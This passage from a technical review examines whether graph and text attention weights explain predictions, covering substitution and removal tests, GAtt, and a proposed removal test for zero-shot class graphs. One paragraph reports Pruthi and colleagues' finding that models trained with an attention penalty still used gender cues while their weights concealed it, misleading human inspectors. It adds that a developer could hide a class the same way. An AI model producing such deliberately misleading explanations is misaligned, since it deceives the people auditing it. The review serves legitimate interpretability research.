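Shin and colleagues tested GAtt on graphs of linked documents, such as scientific papers and web pages, which the network sorts into categories. For 100 target nodes in each dataset, they weakened one edge at a time and measured how much the network's confidence in its prediction fell. The next table gives the correlation between that drop and the edge's score in two-layer networks.

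| Dataset | Original attention, GAtt | Original attention, average | GATv2, GAtt | GATv2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The improvement was very large for the original formula, and it was similar on the other three datasets. Multiplying by the later weights mattered most in deeper networks. Without that step, the correlation on Pubmed fell from 0.88 to 0.77 with two layers, and from 0.85 to 0.42 with three.

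With GATv2 the correlations are low even for GAtt, so the formula that can match pairs of nodes has weights that are harder to use as an explanation. GAtt does better when the test is only whether weakening an edge changes the predicted category. On that test, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, GAtt scored between 0.73 and 1.00 with two-layer GATv2 networks.

The low correlations may be partly due to how Shin and colleagues weakened the edges. They set an edge's score to zero before the softmax, but a score of zero still receives some weight. In the Serval example, Lion's score is already zero, so the test would show that Lion has no effect. If a score is negative, setting it to zero strengthens the edge. The original formula shrinks negative scores but GATv2 does not, so the change could strengthen edges more in GATv2. Shin and colleagues leave the effect of different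 attention designs to future work.

GAtt scores edges, while X-ZSL needs scores for seen classes, so the total that rollout gives for each input is closer to what it needs. However, both methods add up weights and ignore the vectors. In the one-layer Serval example, they would still put Cat first. To correct both faults at once, one has to combine the paths with the dot product from the beginning of this section. For a network with two layers and no non-linear functions, the contribution of class j to the score of class i is

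( Σₖ βᵢₖ αₖⱼ ) × ( V W hⱼ · x )

Here α and W are the weights and matrix of the first layer, β and V are those of the second, and hⱼ is the word vector of class j. The first bracket is the total weight of all the paths from j to i, and the second is what the word vector adds to the score per unit of weight. If the total weight is 0.15 from Zebra to Horse and 0.05 from Donkey to Horse, but the second bracket is 1 for Zebra and 4 for Donkey, then Donkey contributes 0.20 to the score and Zebra 0.15.

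## Whether other attention weights could give the same prediction

Ranking neighbours by contribution still takes the attention weights as given. The Alternatives premise is that other weights would have given another result.

### Very different weights, nearly the same output

Most of the evidence comes from text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the premise on tasks that included rating film reviews, finding signs of diabetes in hospital notes, and answering questions. They also used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other.

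Their main model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. It read each text in both directions and produced a vector hₜ for each word t, which also reflects the words around it. For a yes-or-no task, the model then computes

ŷ = σ( θ · Σₜ αₜ hₜ )

The α are softmax attention weights over the words, θ is a learned weight vector, and σ turns the score into a probability. The computation in a class graph is similar, since the system also adds up weighted vectors and takes a dot product.

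Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how quickly the output changes when the word's input changes slightly and the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out measure is the change in output after deleting the word. They used Kendall's τ to compare the rankings, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The table gives averages over the test texts for four of the tasks. Its last column is for a simpler model that processes each word on its own before the attention layer.

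| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews (positive) | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey (baseball) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes (positive) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

For the baseball messages, the LSTM's attention weights are nearly unrelated to either measure. The simpler model's weights are much more closely related to them, probably because its vector for a word contains only that word. In the LSTM, a weight on a word is a weight on a mixture of that word and its surroundings. The journal version of X-ZSL is more like the LSTM in this respect, since its graph convolutions mix the classes before the attention layer runs.

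Jain and Wallace do not treat gradient or leave-one-out scores as ground truth, and they concede that a text's many irrelevant words may add noise to τ. But on every dataset except SNLI, the two measures agreed with each other better than leave-one-out agreed with attention, so noise is unlikely to fully explain the weaker agreement with attention.

They then changed only the attention weights, shuffling them among the words of each text 100 times and recording the median change in the output. In one very negative film review, the model had put a lot of weight on the word "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling moved that probability by a median of 0.006. Shuffling also had little effect on many other texts, including some in which a single word had most of the weight.

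Shuffling changes the weights at random, so they also searched for the most different weights that would keep the output within 0.01 of the original (0.05 for question answering). They measured difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that have no word in common. The search often found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. For the film review, it found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and still gave an output of 0.01.

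Patients with diabetes were the main exception. When the model had correctly identified the disease, changing the weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these notes are strong evidence of diabetes, so the prediction depends on them.

They argue that if the weight on "waste" explains the prediction, moving that weight to a very different word should change the prediction. Moving it to "was" does not, and in their view the two words cannot both be responsible. They conclude that a display highlighting "waste" is misleading.

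The weak point is the claim that only one of the words can be responsible. The original model did multiply the vector for "waste" by a large weight, whatever other weights would have done. The search shows only that the prediction did not depend on this particular set of weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a prediction may have several good explanations, and that the model's own attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights they found.

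### Two objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter answered the same year. They found the comparison with gradients and deletions convincing, but thought the search for other weights did not support the conclusion.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection was that attention weights depend on the model that produces them. The attention layer computes the weights from the hidden vectors, and training adjusts that layer along with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights and picked new ones separately for each text, without showing that any single trained model would produce all these substitutes.

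The other objection was that finding a second explanation does not refute the first. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the model reduces them to one number, so more than one set of weights could probably produce that number.

The point about detached weights is a good reason not to treat "was" as an equally good account of what the model did. It defends dependence less convincingly, because we test for dependence by changing the weights inside a fixed model. The point about multiple explanations defends the ingredient reading, which requires only that the word's vector went into the sum. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that someone who wants to know whether high weights lead a model to its prediction can reasonably require the explanation to be unique.

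### Four tests of trained attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on the yes-or-no tasks, using the same LSTM design. In the simplest, they replaced the learned weights with equal ones to see whether the model got worse. They measured this with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of positive predictions that are right and the share of positive cases found.

| | Diabetes | Anaemia | IMDb | SST | AG News | 20 Newsgroups |
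|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 | 0.964 | 0.942 |
| Equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 | 0.960 | 0.934 |

SST consists of single sentences from film reviews, and the anaemia task is to tell chronic from acute cases. Learned attention clearly helped with the hospital notes but hardly helped with the news. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news datasets because, in their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept SST as a borderline case. By that standard, the ImageNet task on which plain averaging beat graph attention would be unlikely to yield meaningful weights.

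They next trained the same model eight times from different random starting values, to see how much the attention weights vary without an adversary. The weights varied surprisingly little on SST, but a great deal on notes from patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there less remarkable. For X-ZSL, this weakens the case against attention, but it also means that training the same system again could produce different evidence.

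The third test used frozen attention weights from a trained LSTM in a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help this network too. The last row of the next table is for the fourth test, where the weights come from a model trained to produce different ones.

| Weights in the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
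|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simpler network performs better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, though the gain on SST is small. The LSTM's weights evidently carry information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words, because a word can be useful to the simpler network even if the LSTM didn't use it.

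The fourth test answers their own complaint about detached weights. They trained a complete second model, the adversary, to imitate the first model's outputs while attending to different words. For each text, its loss is

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

Here a is the adversary and b is the original model. TVD measures the difference between their outputs, KL measures the distance between their attention weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that distance. The adversary must use one set of parameters for every text, so it can't choose attention weights for each text independently.

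| Best adversary at a distance above 0.4 | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights (maximum 0.69) | 0.409 | 0.481 | 0.514 | 0.405 |
| Difference in output | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.014 |
| F1 score | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |

These adversaries are as accurate as the original models. Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that predictions suffer at greater distances, and that Jain and Wallace's search made the weights seem considerably freer to vary than they are. That is right for diabetes, where the F1 score falls to 0.690 at a distance of 0.646. It is much less clear for IMDb, where an adversary at a distance of 0.615, not far from the maximum, still scored 0.905, and its outputs differed from the original's by 0.022. The outputs of a model trained only to imitate the original's, with no reward for different weights, already differed by 0.011.

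On film reviews, a whole model can be trained to give nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights. Those IMDb weights are poor guides for the simpler network, which scores 0.700 with them. This is probably because the adversary's LSTM moves information between its hidden vectors, so a weight on "was" can pick up what the model learned from "waste". The simpler network has no such vectors. If this explanation is right, the adversary's weights work only with its own vectors, and it would be a mistake to read them as a list of important words. The original model's weights may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

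The two sides ended up closer than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that an LSTM's attention weights agree poorly with importance measures based on gradients and deletions. They also accept that very different weights can give nearly the same predictions on some tasks, and that this is harder to achieve for positive diabetes cases. Wiegreffe and Pinter also advise caution about treating attention as the one faithful explanation of a prediction. The two sides still disagree mostly about how far an explanation must rule out alternatives.

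### The later dispute

Much of the later work suggests that the answer depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial training failed to produce different weights when extended to question answering and sentence pairs. Vashishth and colleagues, as reviewed in *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), make a similar distinction between tasks. They argue that when the input is a single text, attention acts as a gate that lets some words through, and its weights explain little. When the model must relate two texts, as in translation, altering the weights seriously harms performance.

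It is unclear which case class graphs belong to. Their attention weights compare pairs of classes, which suggests the second. But the original graph attention formula ranks shared neighbours the same way for every class, so in practice it may act more like a gate.

Other studies in the review address points that both sides of the original dispute had agreed on. Neely and colleagues compared several established explanation methods and found only slight agreement among them. They concluded that nobody should judge attention by whether it matches those methods. This somewhat weakens the evidence from the correlations in the first table, although a correlation of 0.05 is still low.

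Pruthi and colleagues trained models on data in which gender predicted the answer, and penalised attention to words such as pronouns. The models still used those words, but the attention weights no longer showed it, and people who looked at the weights thought the models were unbiased. A developer could presumably use the same kind of penalty to hide an embarrassing seen class from a zero-shot explanation.

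Bibal and colleagues complain that most contributors to the debate test one or two tasks of their own choosing and use different networks, so the results are hard to combine. Two years later, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side. In graph research, *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) describes attention's value as an explanation as contested.

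Recent experiments rely more on intervention. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of commas, articles and similar tokens in four small language models. At the strongest setting, these tokens received 16–24% more attention. GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models behaved no better, the larger LLaMA model seemed to behave worse, and the effects on OPT roughly cancelled out.

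This is weaker evidence against the Alternatives premise than it may appear. In OPT, the average weight on one of these tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131, a small change compared with those Jain and Wallace made. The researchers also checked the increase only for tokens five places back, whereas the null results are for distances of 40 to 90.

*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) found that the same attention mechanism in a fake-speech detector could pass a test of faithfulness in one setting and fail it in another. Attention correlated with measured causal effect at 0.62 for recordings replayed through a loudspeaker, but at −0.28 for computer-generated speech, which was not statistically significant. The attention weights were numerically stable in both settings, so stability alone does not show that they are faithful.

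### When the weights are not unique

All these experiments test whether different weights give nearly the same output. For a single attention layer, we can also work out when different weights give exactly the same output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, call attention weights identifiable if the attention head's output uniquely determines them.

Suppose a head adds up n vectors vⱼ of d numbers each, with weights αⱼ. Changing each weight by δⱼ leaves the output alone if

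Σⱼ δⱼ vⱼ = 0 and Σⱼ δⱼ = 0

A change to the attention weights leaves the output the same if it keeps the weighted sum of the value vectors the same. The new weights must also still add up to one. With n tokens and value vectors of dimension d, these two conditions give d + 1 linear equations in n unknowns, which always have a nonzero solution if n is greater than d + 1. Softmax weights are all positive, so adding a small enough multiple of that solution keeps them positive. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give exactly the same output.

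In BERT, d is 64, so this happens for every text of more than 65 tokens. The alternatives may still be close to the original weights, because the weights can move only until one reaches zero. That may happen almost immediately if the weight was tiny to begin with.

The Serval example has vectors of two numbers, so four neighbours are enough. (With Cat, Cheetah and Lion alone, the weights are unique.) Suppose Leopard is a fourth neighbour, and its transformed vector is (1.1, 0.55), exactly halfway between Cat's (0.2, 0.1) and Cheetah's (2, 1). Taking 0.2 from Cat and 0.2 from Cheetah and giving 0.4 to Leopard then changes nothing:

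0.665 × (0.2, 0.1) + 0.245 × (2, 1) + 0.090 × (−1, 2) + 0 × (1.1, 0.55) ≈ (0.53, 0.49)

0.465 × (0.2, 0.1) + 0.045 × (2, 1) + 0.090 × (−1, 2) + 0.400 × (1.1, 0.55) ≈ (0.53, 0.49)

Softmax cannot give Leopard a weight of exactly zero, but a tiny positive weight would make no practical difference. If only classes with a weight of at least 0.2 count as evidence, the evidence for Serval is Cat and Cheetah in the first case and Cat and Leopard in the second. If Leopard's weight rises to 0.46, with the increase taken equally from Cat and Cheetah, Leopard has the largest weight. The classifier and its score for every possible picture are the same in all these cases.

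*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition that counts substitute weights only if the attention head could compute them itself. The original graph attention formula could not produce either set of weights. It scores each neighbour using a dot product with the same transformed vector that it later uses in the weighted sum. Leopard's vector is halfway between Cat's and Cheetah's, so its score before LeakyReLU is also halfway between theirs.

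If the three sums have the same sign, Leopard's weight must be the geometric mean of Cat's and Cheetah's. Only one set of weights then gives the Serval classifier: about 0.539 for Cat, 0.119 for Cheetah, 0.090 for Lion and 0.253 for Leopard. If the signs differ, Leopard's weight can be lower than the geometric mean but not lower than the smaller of those two weights, so it still can't be 0 or 0.400. A layer that computed its scores with a separate matrix, as transformers do, would allow a wider range of weights.

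### Can one set of weights stand for all of them?

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. The remainder, which they call effective attention, is the same for all sets of weights that give the same output. In BERT, it is identical to the ordinary weights for texts shorter than 64 tokens and increasingly different for longer ones. The large weights on separator tokens in the middle layers disappear, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that these tokens have very short vectors.

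Effective attention weights need not add up to one, and some may be negative. To fix this, Naim and Asher (2024) devised a variant called efficient attention in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*. Its weights add up to one but can still be negative. Naim and Asher mistakenly thought they had proved otherwise. For example, if three inputs have values 0, 1 and 2 and attention weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the third input's efficient attention weight is about −0.15.

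Naim and Asher applied the method to Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models. They report that when an adversarial model closely imitated the original model's predictions, its efficient weights were also close to the original's. They see this as restoring the explanatory value of attention. Bibal and colleagues had earlier named effective attention as a promising direction.

The four-neighbour example is less encouraging. Every row of this table gives the same Serval classifier:

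| | Cat | Cheetah | Lion | Leopard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Substitute weights | 0.465 | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.400 |
| Effective attention | 0.024 | 0.237 | 0.090 | 0.131 |
| Efficient attention | 0.513 | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.303 |

Cat comes last under effective attention and first under efficient attention. Both methods assign Leopard a share of the classifier even if the network gave it no weight. Each method uses a mathematical convention to reach a unique answer, which describes the output better than it describes how the network produced it.

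### Substitutes in a real class graph

The following argument is derived from the formulas above and is not a published result. It applies to one attention layer with one set of weights, with the transformed vectors held fixed.

A real unseen classifier for ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers, compared with two in the toy example. Substitute weights must satisfy 2,049 equations, one for each number and one for the total, but a class with three neighbours has only three weights to change. An exact substitute therefore exists only if the three neighbours' vectors lie on one straight line. With more neighbours, such a coincidence can occur in more ways, but it remains unlikely in a space of hundreds of dimensions.

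Fewer than 2,050 neighbours can be enough to guarantee a substitute. In a one-layer network, the transformed vectors all come from word vectors of 300 numbers, so they fill at most 300 dimensions, and 302 neighbours are enough. A species at the bottom of WordNet has far fewer, even in the graph of Kampffmeyer and colleagues, which connects it to all its ancestors. An attention layer covering all 40 seen animals of AWA2 would also fall well short. The proof by Brunner and colleagues therefore seldom applies to class graphs of this kind, unless a later step discards information, for example by setting negative numbers to zero.

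Keeping the predicted label is far easier than keeping the classifier. Suppose a picture with features x gets the label i, and class i beats the runner-up by a margin m. New weights for class i change its score by

Σⱼ δⱼ (vⱼ · x)

The label stays the same as long as this sum is greater than −m. This single inequality replaces the 2,049 equations. Any small enough change in the weights satisfies it, and large changes often do too.

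In the three-neighbour example, suppose Serval's only rival is Lynx, with the classifier (0.2, 0.6), and someone swaps the weights of Cat and Lion. Lion's weight is now 0.665 and Cat's is 0.090, and the Serval classifier changes from (0.53, 0.49) to (−0.16, 1.58).

| Picture | Serval score, original weights | Serval score, swapped weights | Lynx score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.02 | 1.43 | 0.80 |
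| (1, 0) | 0.53 | −0.16 | 0.20 |

The picture (1, 1) is predicted to be a serval either way, although the main evidence changes from Cat to Lion. The prediction for the picture (1, 0) changes from serval to lynx.

Jain and Wallace could choose new weights for each text, so each set had to preserve only one output. A class graph has the same weights for every picture, so substitute weights for Serval have to satisfy the inequality for every picture whose label they are meant to preserve. That makes very different weights harder to find than in a text classifier. How much harder depends on the margins and on how similar the neighbours' vectors are. If Cat and Cheetah have nearly the same vector, moving weight between them will hardly change Serval's score for any picture.

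One could measure this without further training. The transformed vectors and image features of a finished network are enough to search for the attention weights that differ most from the original ones while keeping, say, 99% of the predicted labels for each unseen class. An explanation based on Zebra would be more convincing if Zebra still had the largest weight in every such set.

Matching the prediction would probably be easier with an adversary like the one Wiegreffe and Pinter trained, because it could change the vectors as well as the weights, as in the averaging network that gave the same Serval classifier. A real class graph network has millions of parameters and at most about 1,000 seen classifiers to fit, so there could be many such alternatives. But they would also have to give the same predictions for the unseen classes, and fitting the seen classes does not guarantee that.

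## What happens when high-attention inputs are removed

A removal test takes one class out of the sum, whereas substituting other attention weights keeps every class in it. Removal is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether a prediction depended on something. According to the Removal premise, removing a high-weight class matters more to the prediction than removing a low-weight one. Anyone with a trained network can check this without retraining it.

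### Taking Cat out of Serval

For the picture with features (1, 1), the Serval score is about 1.02, and Cat contributes 0.20 of it. One might expect the score to fall to 0.82 without Cat. But if we delete Cat from the graph, the softmax runs over Cheetah and Lion alone, and their weights rise from 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.731 and 0.269. The score becomes

0.731 × 3 + 0.269 × 1 ≈ 2.46

So the score more than doubles when Serval loses the class with the most attention. Deleting Cheetah instead lowers it to about 0.38.

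This happens because attention computes a weighted average, and an average rises when it loses a below-average item. If vⱼ is the dot product of neighbour j's transformed vector with the picture, and s is the original score, then deleting j and renormalising changes the score by

αⱼ (s − vⱼ) / (1 − αⱼ)

Removing Cat and redistributing its weight to the other neighbours raises the score, because Cat's dot product of 0.3 is below the original score of 1.02. Removing Cheetah in the same way lowers the score, because its dot product is 3. The change after removing Cat depends on how Cat compares with the neighbours that receive its weight, so it doesn't measure Cat's contribution, which is the amount of the original score that came from Cat.

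Two other ways to remove a class are to set its weight to zero without changing the other weights, or to keep its weight and replace its vector with something neutral, such as the average of the three transformed vectors. The table gives the Serval score in each case.

| Class removed | Zeroing | Zeroing and renormalising | Replacing with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
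| Cat | 0.82 | 2.46 | 1.78 |
| Cheetah | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Lion | 0.93 | 1.03 | 1.06 |

Removing Cat lowers the score with one method and raises it with the other two. Removing Cheetah changes the score most with zeroing, while removing Cat changes it most with the other two methods. A report that an input "mattered when removed" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the method. The predicted label depends less on the method in this example. If Serval's only rival is Lynx, which scores 0.80 on this picture, removing Cheetah changes the label with all three methods, and removing Cat or Lion never does.

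Much of Cat's apparent effect also comes from vector length. Cat's vector is very short, so removing it makes the Serval classifier longer and all its scores grow. If the system rescales every classifier to length one, as in Wang and colleagues' design, the Serval score is 1.41 with or without Cat, but 1.16 without Cheetah. Rescaling also makes zeroing and renormalising equivalent, since both leave vectors pointing in the same direction.

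### Removing words and sentences

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran removal tests on text classifiers. The models sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some models had one attention layer over all the words, and others had a layer over the words of each sentence and a final layer over the sentences.

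Jain and Wallace had deleted words from the text itself, but Serrano and Smith removed items at the final attention layer. They set those items' weights to zero and renormalised the rest, because the summed vector would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training. The test is deliberately lenient because it ignores what earlier layers did to the words and checks only whether attention ranks its own inputs correctly.

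They first removed the item with the highest attention weight and, separately, another item chosen at random. The table shows how often each removal changed the predicted class in models that attend over sentences and use a recurrent network to read the whole text in order.

| Which removal changed the prediction | Yahoo Answers | IMDb | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the highest-weight item | 8.7% | 12.2% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
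| Only the random item | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Both | 0.5% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Neither | 89.6% | 84.2% | 87.1% | 87.7% |

When only one of the two removals changed the prediction, it was usually the removal of the highest-weight item, almost three times as often as the other removal on Amazon and almost nine times as often on IMDb. This supports the Removal premise. But removing that item left the prediction unchanged in more than 85% of texts, even though these models typically attend to ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that the relevant information is often spread over a document. For example, any of several sentences may be enough to show that a question is about sport.

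Comparing with a random item is also a weak test of attention. By the formula above, the effect of removing an item is proportional to α / (1 − α), which is 2.0 for Cat and 0.1 for Lion. Even if the attention weights were arbitrary, the network's output would tend to change more when the highest-weight item was removed than when a random one was. The result shows that large weights tend to have large effects, but not that the right items have large weights.

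In a second, harder test, Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time from the top of a ranking until the prediction changed. A good ranking should require few removals. They compared four rankings: by attention weight, at random, by gradient, and by gradient times attention weight. The gradient measures how quickly the probability of the predicted class changes with an item's attention weight.

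Ranking inputs by attention often needed fewer removals than a random order, but in many cases it needed far more than ranking them by gradient. Sixteen of the models mixed information between neighbouring words or sentences before the attention layer. In ten of these, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the texts. In all sixteen, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often reduced the number of removals slightly further.

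In a class graph with one attention layer, the gradient of a class score with respect to αⱼ is the dot product vⱼ, and multiplying it by the weight gives neighbour j's contribution. Serrano and Smith's results are therefore a practical reason to rank seen classes by contribution. However, their test favours the gradient, because the gradient comes from the output that the test measures. The gradient also differs from picture to picture, so explaining the horse classifier as a whole would require averaging over many pictures.

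The results depended heavily on whether a model mixed information between words before applying attention. In models that did not, the predictions changed after far fewer removals, and attention ranked the items about as well as the gradient or better. Models that mixed only nearby words fell in between. Recurrent networks seem to spread the information from a few important words over many vectors, so removing one vector has little effect. X-ZSL's graph convolutions mix only nearby classes, so its journal version is probably closest to the models that mixed only nearby words.

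Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance and is not an optimal way to find the items responsible for an output. They tested only text classification and only the final layer.

### Attention as a baseline on graphs

Early on, graph network researchers used attention-based explanations mainly as a baseline to beat. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that searches for a small part of the graph that preserves a network's prediction, and compared it with attention, among other baselines. The network being explained had no attention weights, so the researchers trained a separate graph attention network and averaged its weights over the layers.

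*GNNExplainer: Generating Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) scored explanation methods on artificial graphs with planted patterns, rather than by removing inputs. One graph had 80 five-node "houses" attached to a random graph of 300 nodes. Networks were trained to predict each node's position in a pattern, and an explanation scored well if it ranked the pattern's edges above the others. GNNExplainer beat the baselines by 17.1% on average and by up to 43.0% on the hardest graph. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) also used averaged attention weights as a baseline.

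That was not a fair test of attention, because averaging ignores the paths by which information reaches the node. Shin and colleagues (2025) compared averaged weights with their path-based method, GAtt, and with seven methods that do not use attention. They used the graph with houses and another called Infection, where the correct explanation is the path from an infected node to the target. The table shows some of the scores for three-layer networks. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

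| Method | Houses, original attention | Infection, original attention | Houses, GATv2 | Infection, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAtt | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Averaged attention | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Gradient | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| FastDnX | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

With the path correction, attention ranked at or near the top in all four columns. Averaged attention was worse than GNNExplainer every time, and with GATv2 on Infection it was no better than guessing. Conclusions about attention from the older comparisons therefore largely reflect the use of averaging.

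Tests with planted patterns check whether an explanation matches what the graph's designers expected. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What Matters* that a model may have learned something else, and that an explanation has to match the model's behaviour. Removal tests have an advantage here because they don't require a known correct explanation.

### Removal tests on graphs

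One recent removal test supports using attention weights as evidence. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) describes a system that divides a picture into regions, connects them in a graph attention network, and predicts the type of composition, such as a single centred shape. The researchers ranked the regions by the total attention they received from other regions, then removed regions in three orders and tracked the fall in the model's confidence.

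Removing the highest-ranked regions first lowered the model's confidence fastest, removing regions in random order lowered it more slowly, and removing the lowest-ranked first had the least effect. The area between the confidence curves was 0.145 for highest-first and random order, and 0.104 for random order and lowest-first. Removing just the top region lowered confidence about five times as much as removing one random region. The model's F1 score was 73.8% with only the top three regions and 36.9% with only the bottom three.

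This is good evidence that the ranking carries information about what the model uses. But the test compares attention with chance, which attention also often beat in Serrano and Smith's tests, not with gradients. The system also computes new attention weights for every picture, which a class graph does not.

Beating chance is still meaningful, because other explanations of graph networks often fail to do so. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) reports a test that ranked edges by gradient and removed the top tenth. Across eight datasets, only a few of the eight graph-learning methods tested consistently gave rankings that did better than random edges. Nerini and colleagues generated about two million explanations with eight explainers, none of them identified here as attention, and measured how often each ranking lowered the model's output faster than a random order did.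 Several widely used explainers did poorly.

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, found that zeroing and renormalising can disagree in trained graph networks, as they did in the Serval example. They distinguish deleting an edge, which makes the network recompute its attention weights (as in renormalising), from silencing the edge's message, which leaves all the weights unchanged (as in plain zeroing). In the first layer, the two results differ only because deletion changes the weights of the remaining neighbours.

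They built two rankings of edges, one for each kind of removal, then tested both rankings with both kinds. In nine of the eleven combinations of dataset and network, including all three with GATv2, each ranking did better than the other on the kind of removal it was built for. So a method can outperform others in a removal test partly because its designers and testers defined "remove" the same way.

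Di Mauro and colleagues do not consider either deletion or silencing correct in general. Deletion suits questions about what would happen without a relation between two nodes, and silencing suits questions about the message itself. Deletion seems more natural for testing a claim that the horse classifier depends on the zebra, because a class graph without an edge between them would reserve no weight for the zebra.

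### Inputs the model has never seen

Removal can create an input unlike anything in the training data. *F-Fidelity* (2024) gives the example of covering an image's important pixels with black patches, which makes the image look nothing like a natural photograph. If the prediction then changes, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar patches.

*GInX-Eval* (2023) documents the problem for molecules. When researchers kept only the atoms and bonds that supposedly explained why a molecule was toxic, the network represented the fragment more like a non-toxic molecule. The fragment may have been a bad explanation, or the network may not have been trained on fragments.

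The distortion can reverse a comparison between explanations. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) compares two explanations for a graph with a planted pattern: the pattern itself, which is correct, and a misleading one that contains no information about the label. An ordinary removal score was higher for the misleading explanation (0.042) than for the correct one (0.024). The paper's method removes only a limited, randomly sampled part of the input at a time, so the altered graphs stay closer to normal ones. It gave the correct explanation 0.167 and the misleading one −0.095.

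To make the change gentler, Shin and colleagues zeroed an edge's score before the softmax instead of deleting the edge. Doing the same to Cat would raise the Serval score to 2.00, whereas deleting Cat would raise it to 2.46. Retraining the network after each removal avoids unfamiliar inputs altogether, but it produces a different network from the one to be explained.

Another response is to keep the removal test but draw weaker conclusions from it. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) acknowledges that removal shifts the data and uses the scores only to compare methods under the same procedure. It also shuffles features among the nodes of a graph instead of blanking them. This is reasonable if the distortion is the same for every method, but that is doubtful for attention because removing a high-weight item forces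 a larger adjustment in the remaining weights. Removing Cat triples the other two weights, while removing Lion increases the others by only a tenth.

The objection is probably weaker for class graphs than for photographs. Classes differ widely in how many neighbours they have, and the model applies the same matrices to all of them, so a class with one neighbour fewer is not unusual. The objection becomes serious when a class starts with only one or two neighbours.

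### A removal test for impressive seen classes

There seems to be no published test that deletes high-attention seen classes from a trained zero-shot class graph and compares the effect with other deletions. In the nearest experiments, Wang and colleagues randomly rewired the edges of their graph and also randomly dropped between 5% and 50% of them. Their network had no attention weights to rank the edges by.

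Such a test would be cheap, since it needs no training. For each unseen class with at least three seen neighbours, it could go as follows:

1. Record the class's accuracy on its labelled test images, with the network unchanged.
2. Delete the edge from the seen class with the highest attention weight. Recompute the attention weights and the unseen classifier, and rescale the classifier to length one.
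3. Measure the accuracy again, leaving the classifiers of all the other classes as they were.
4. Restore the edge, then repeat the procedure for a random seen neighbour and for the one with the lowest weight.

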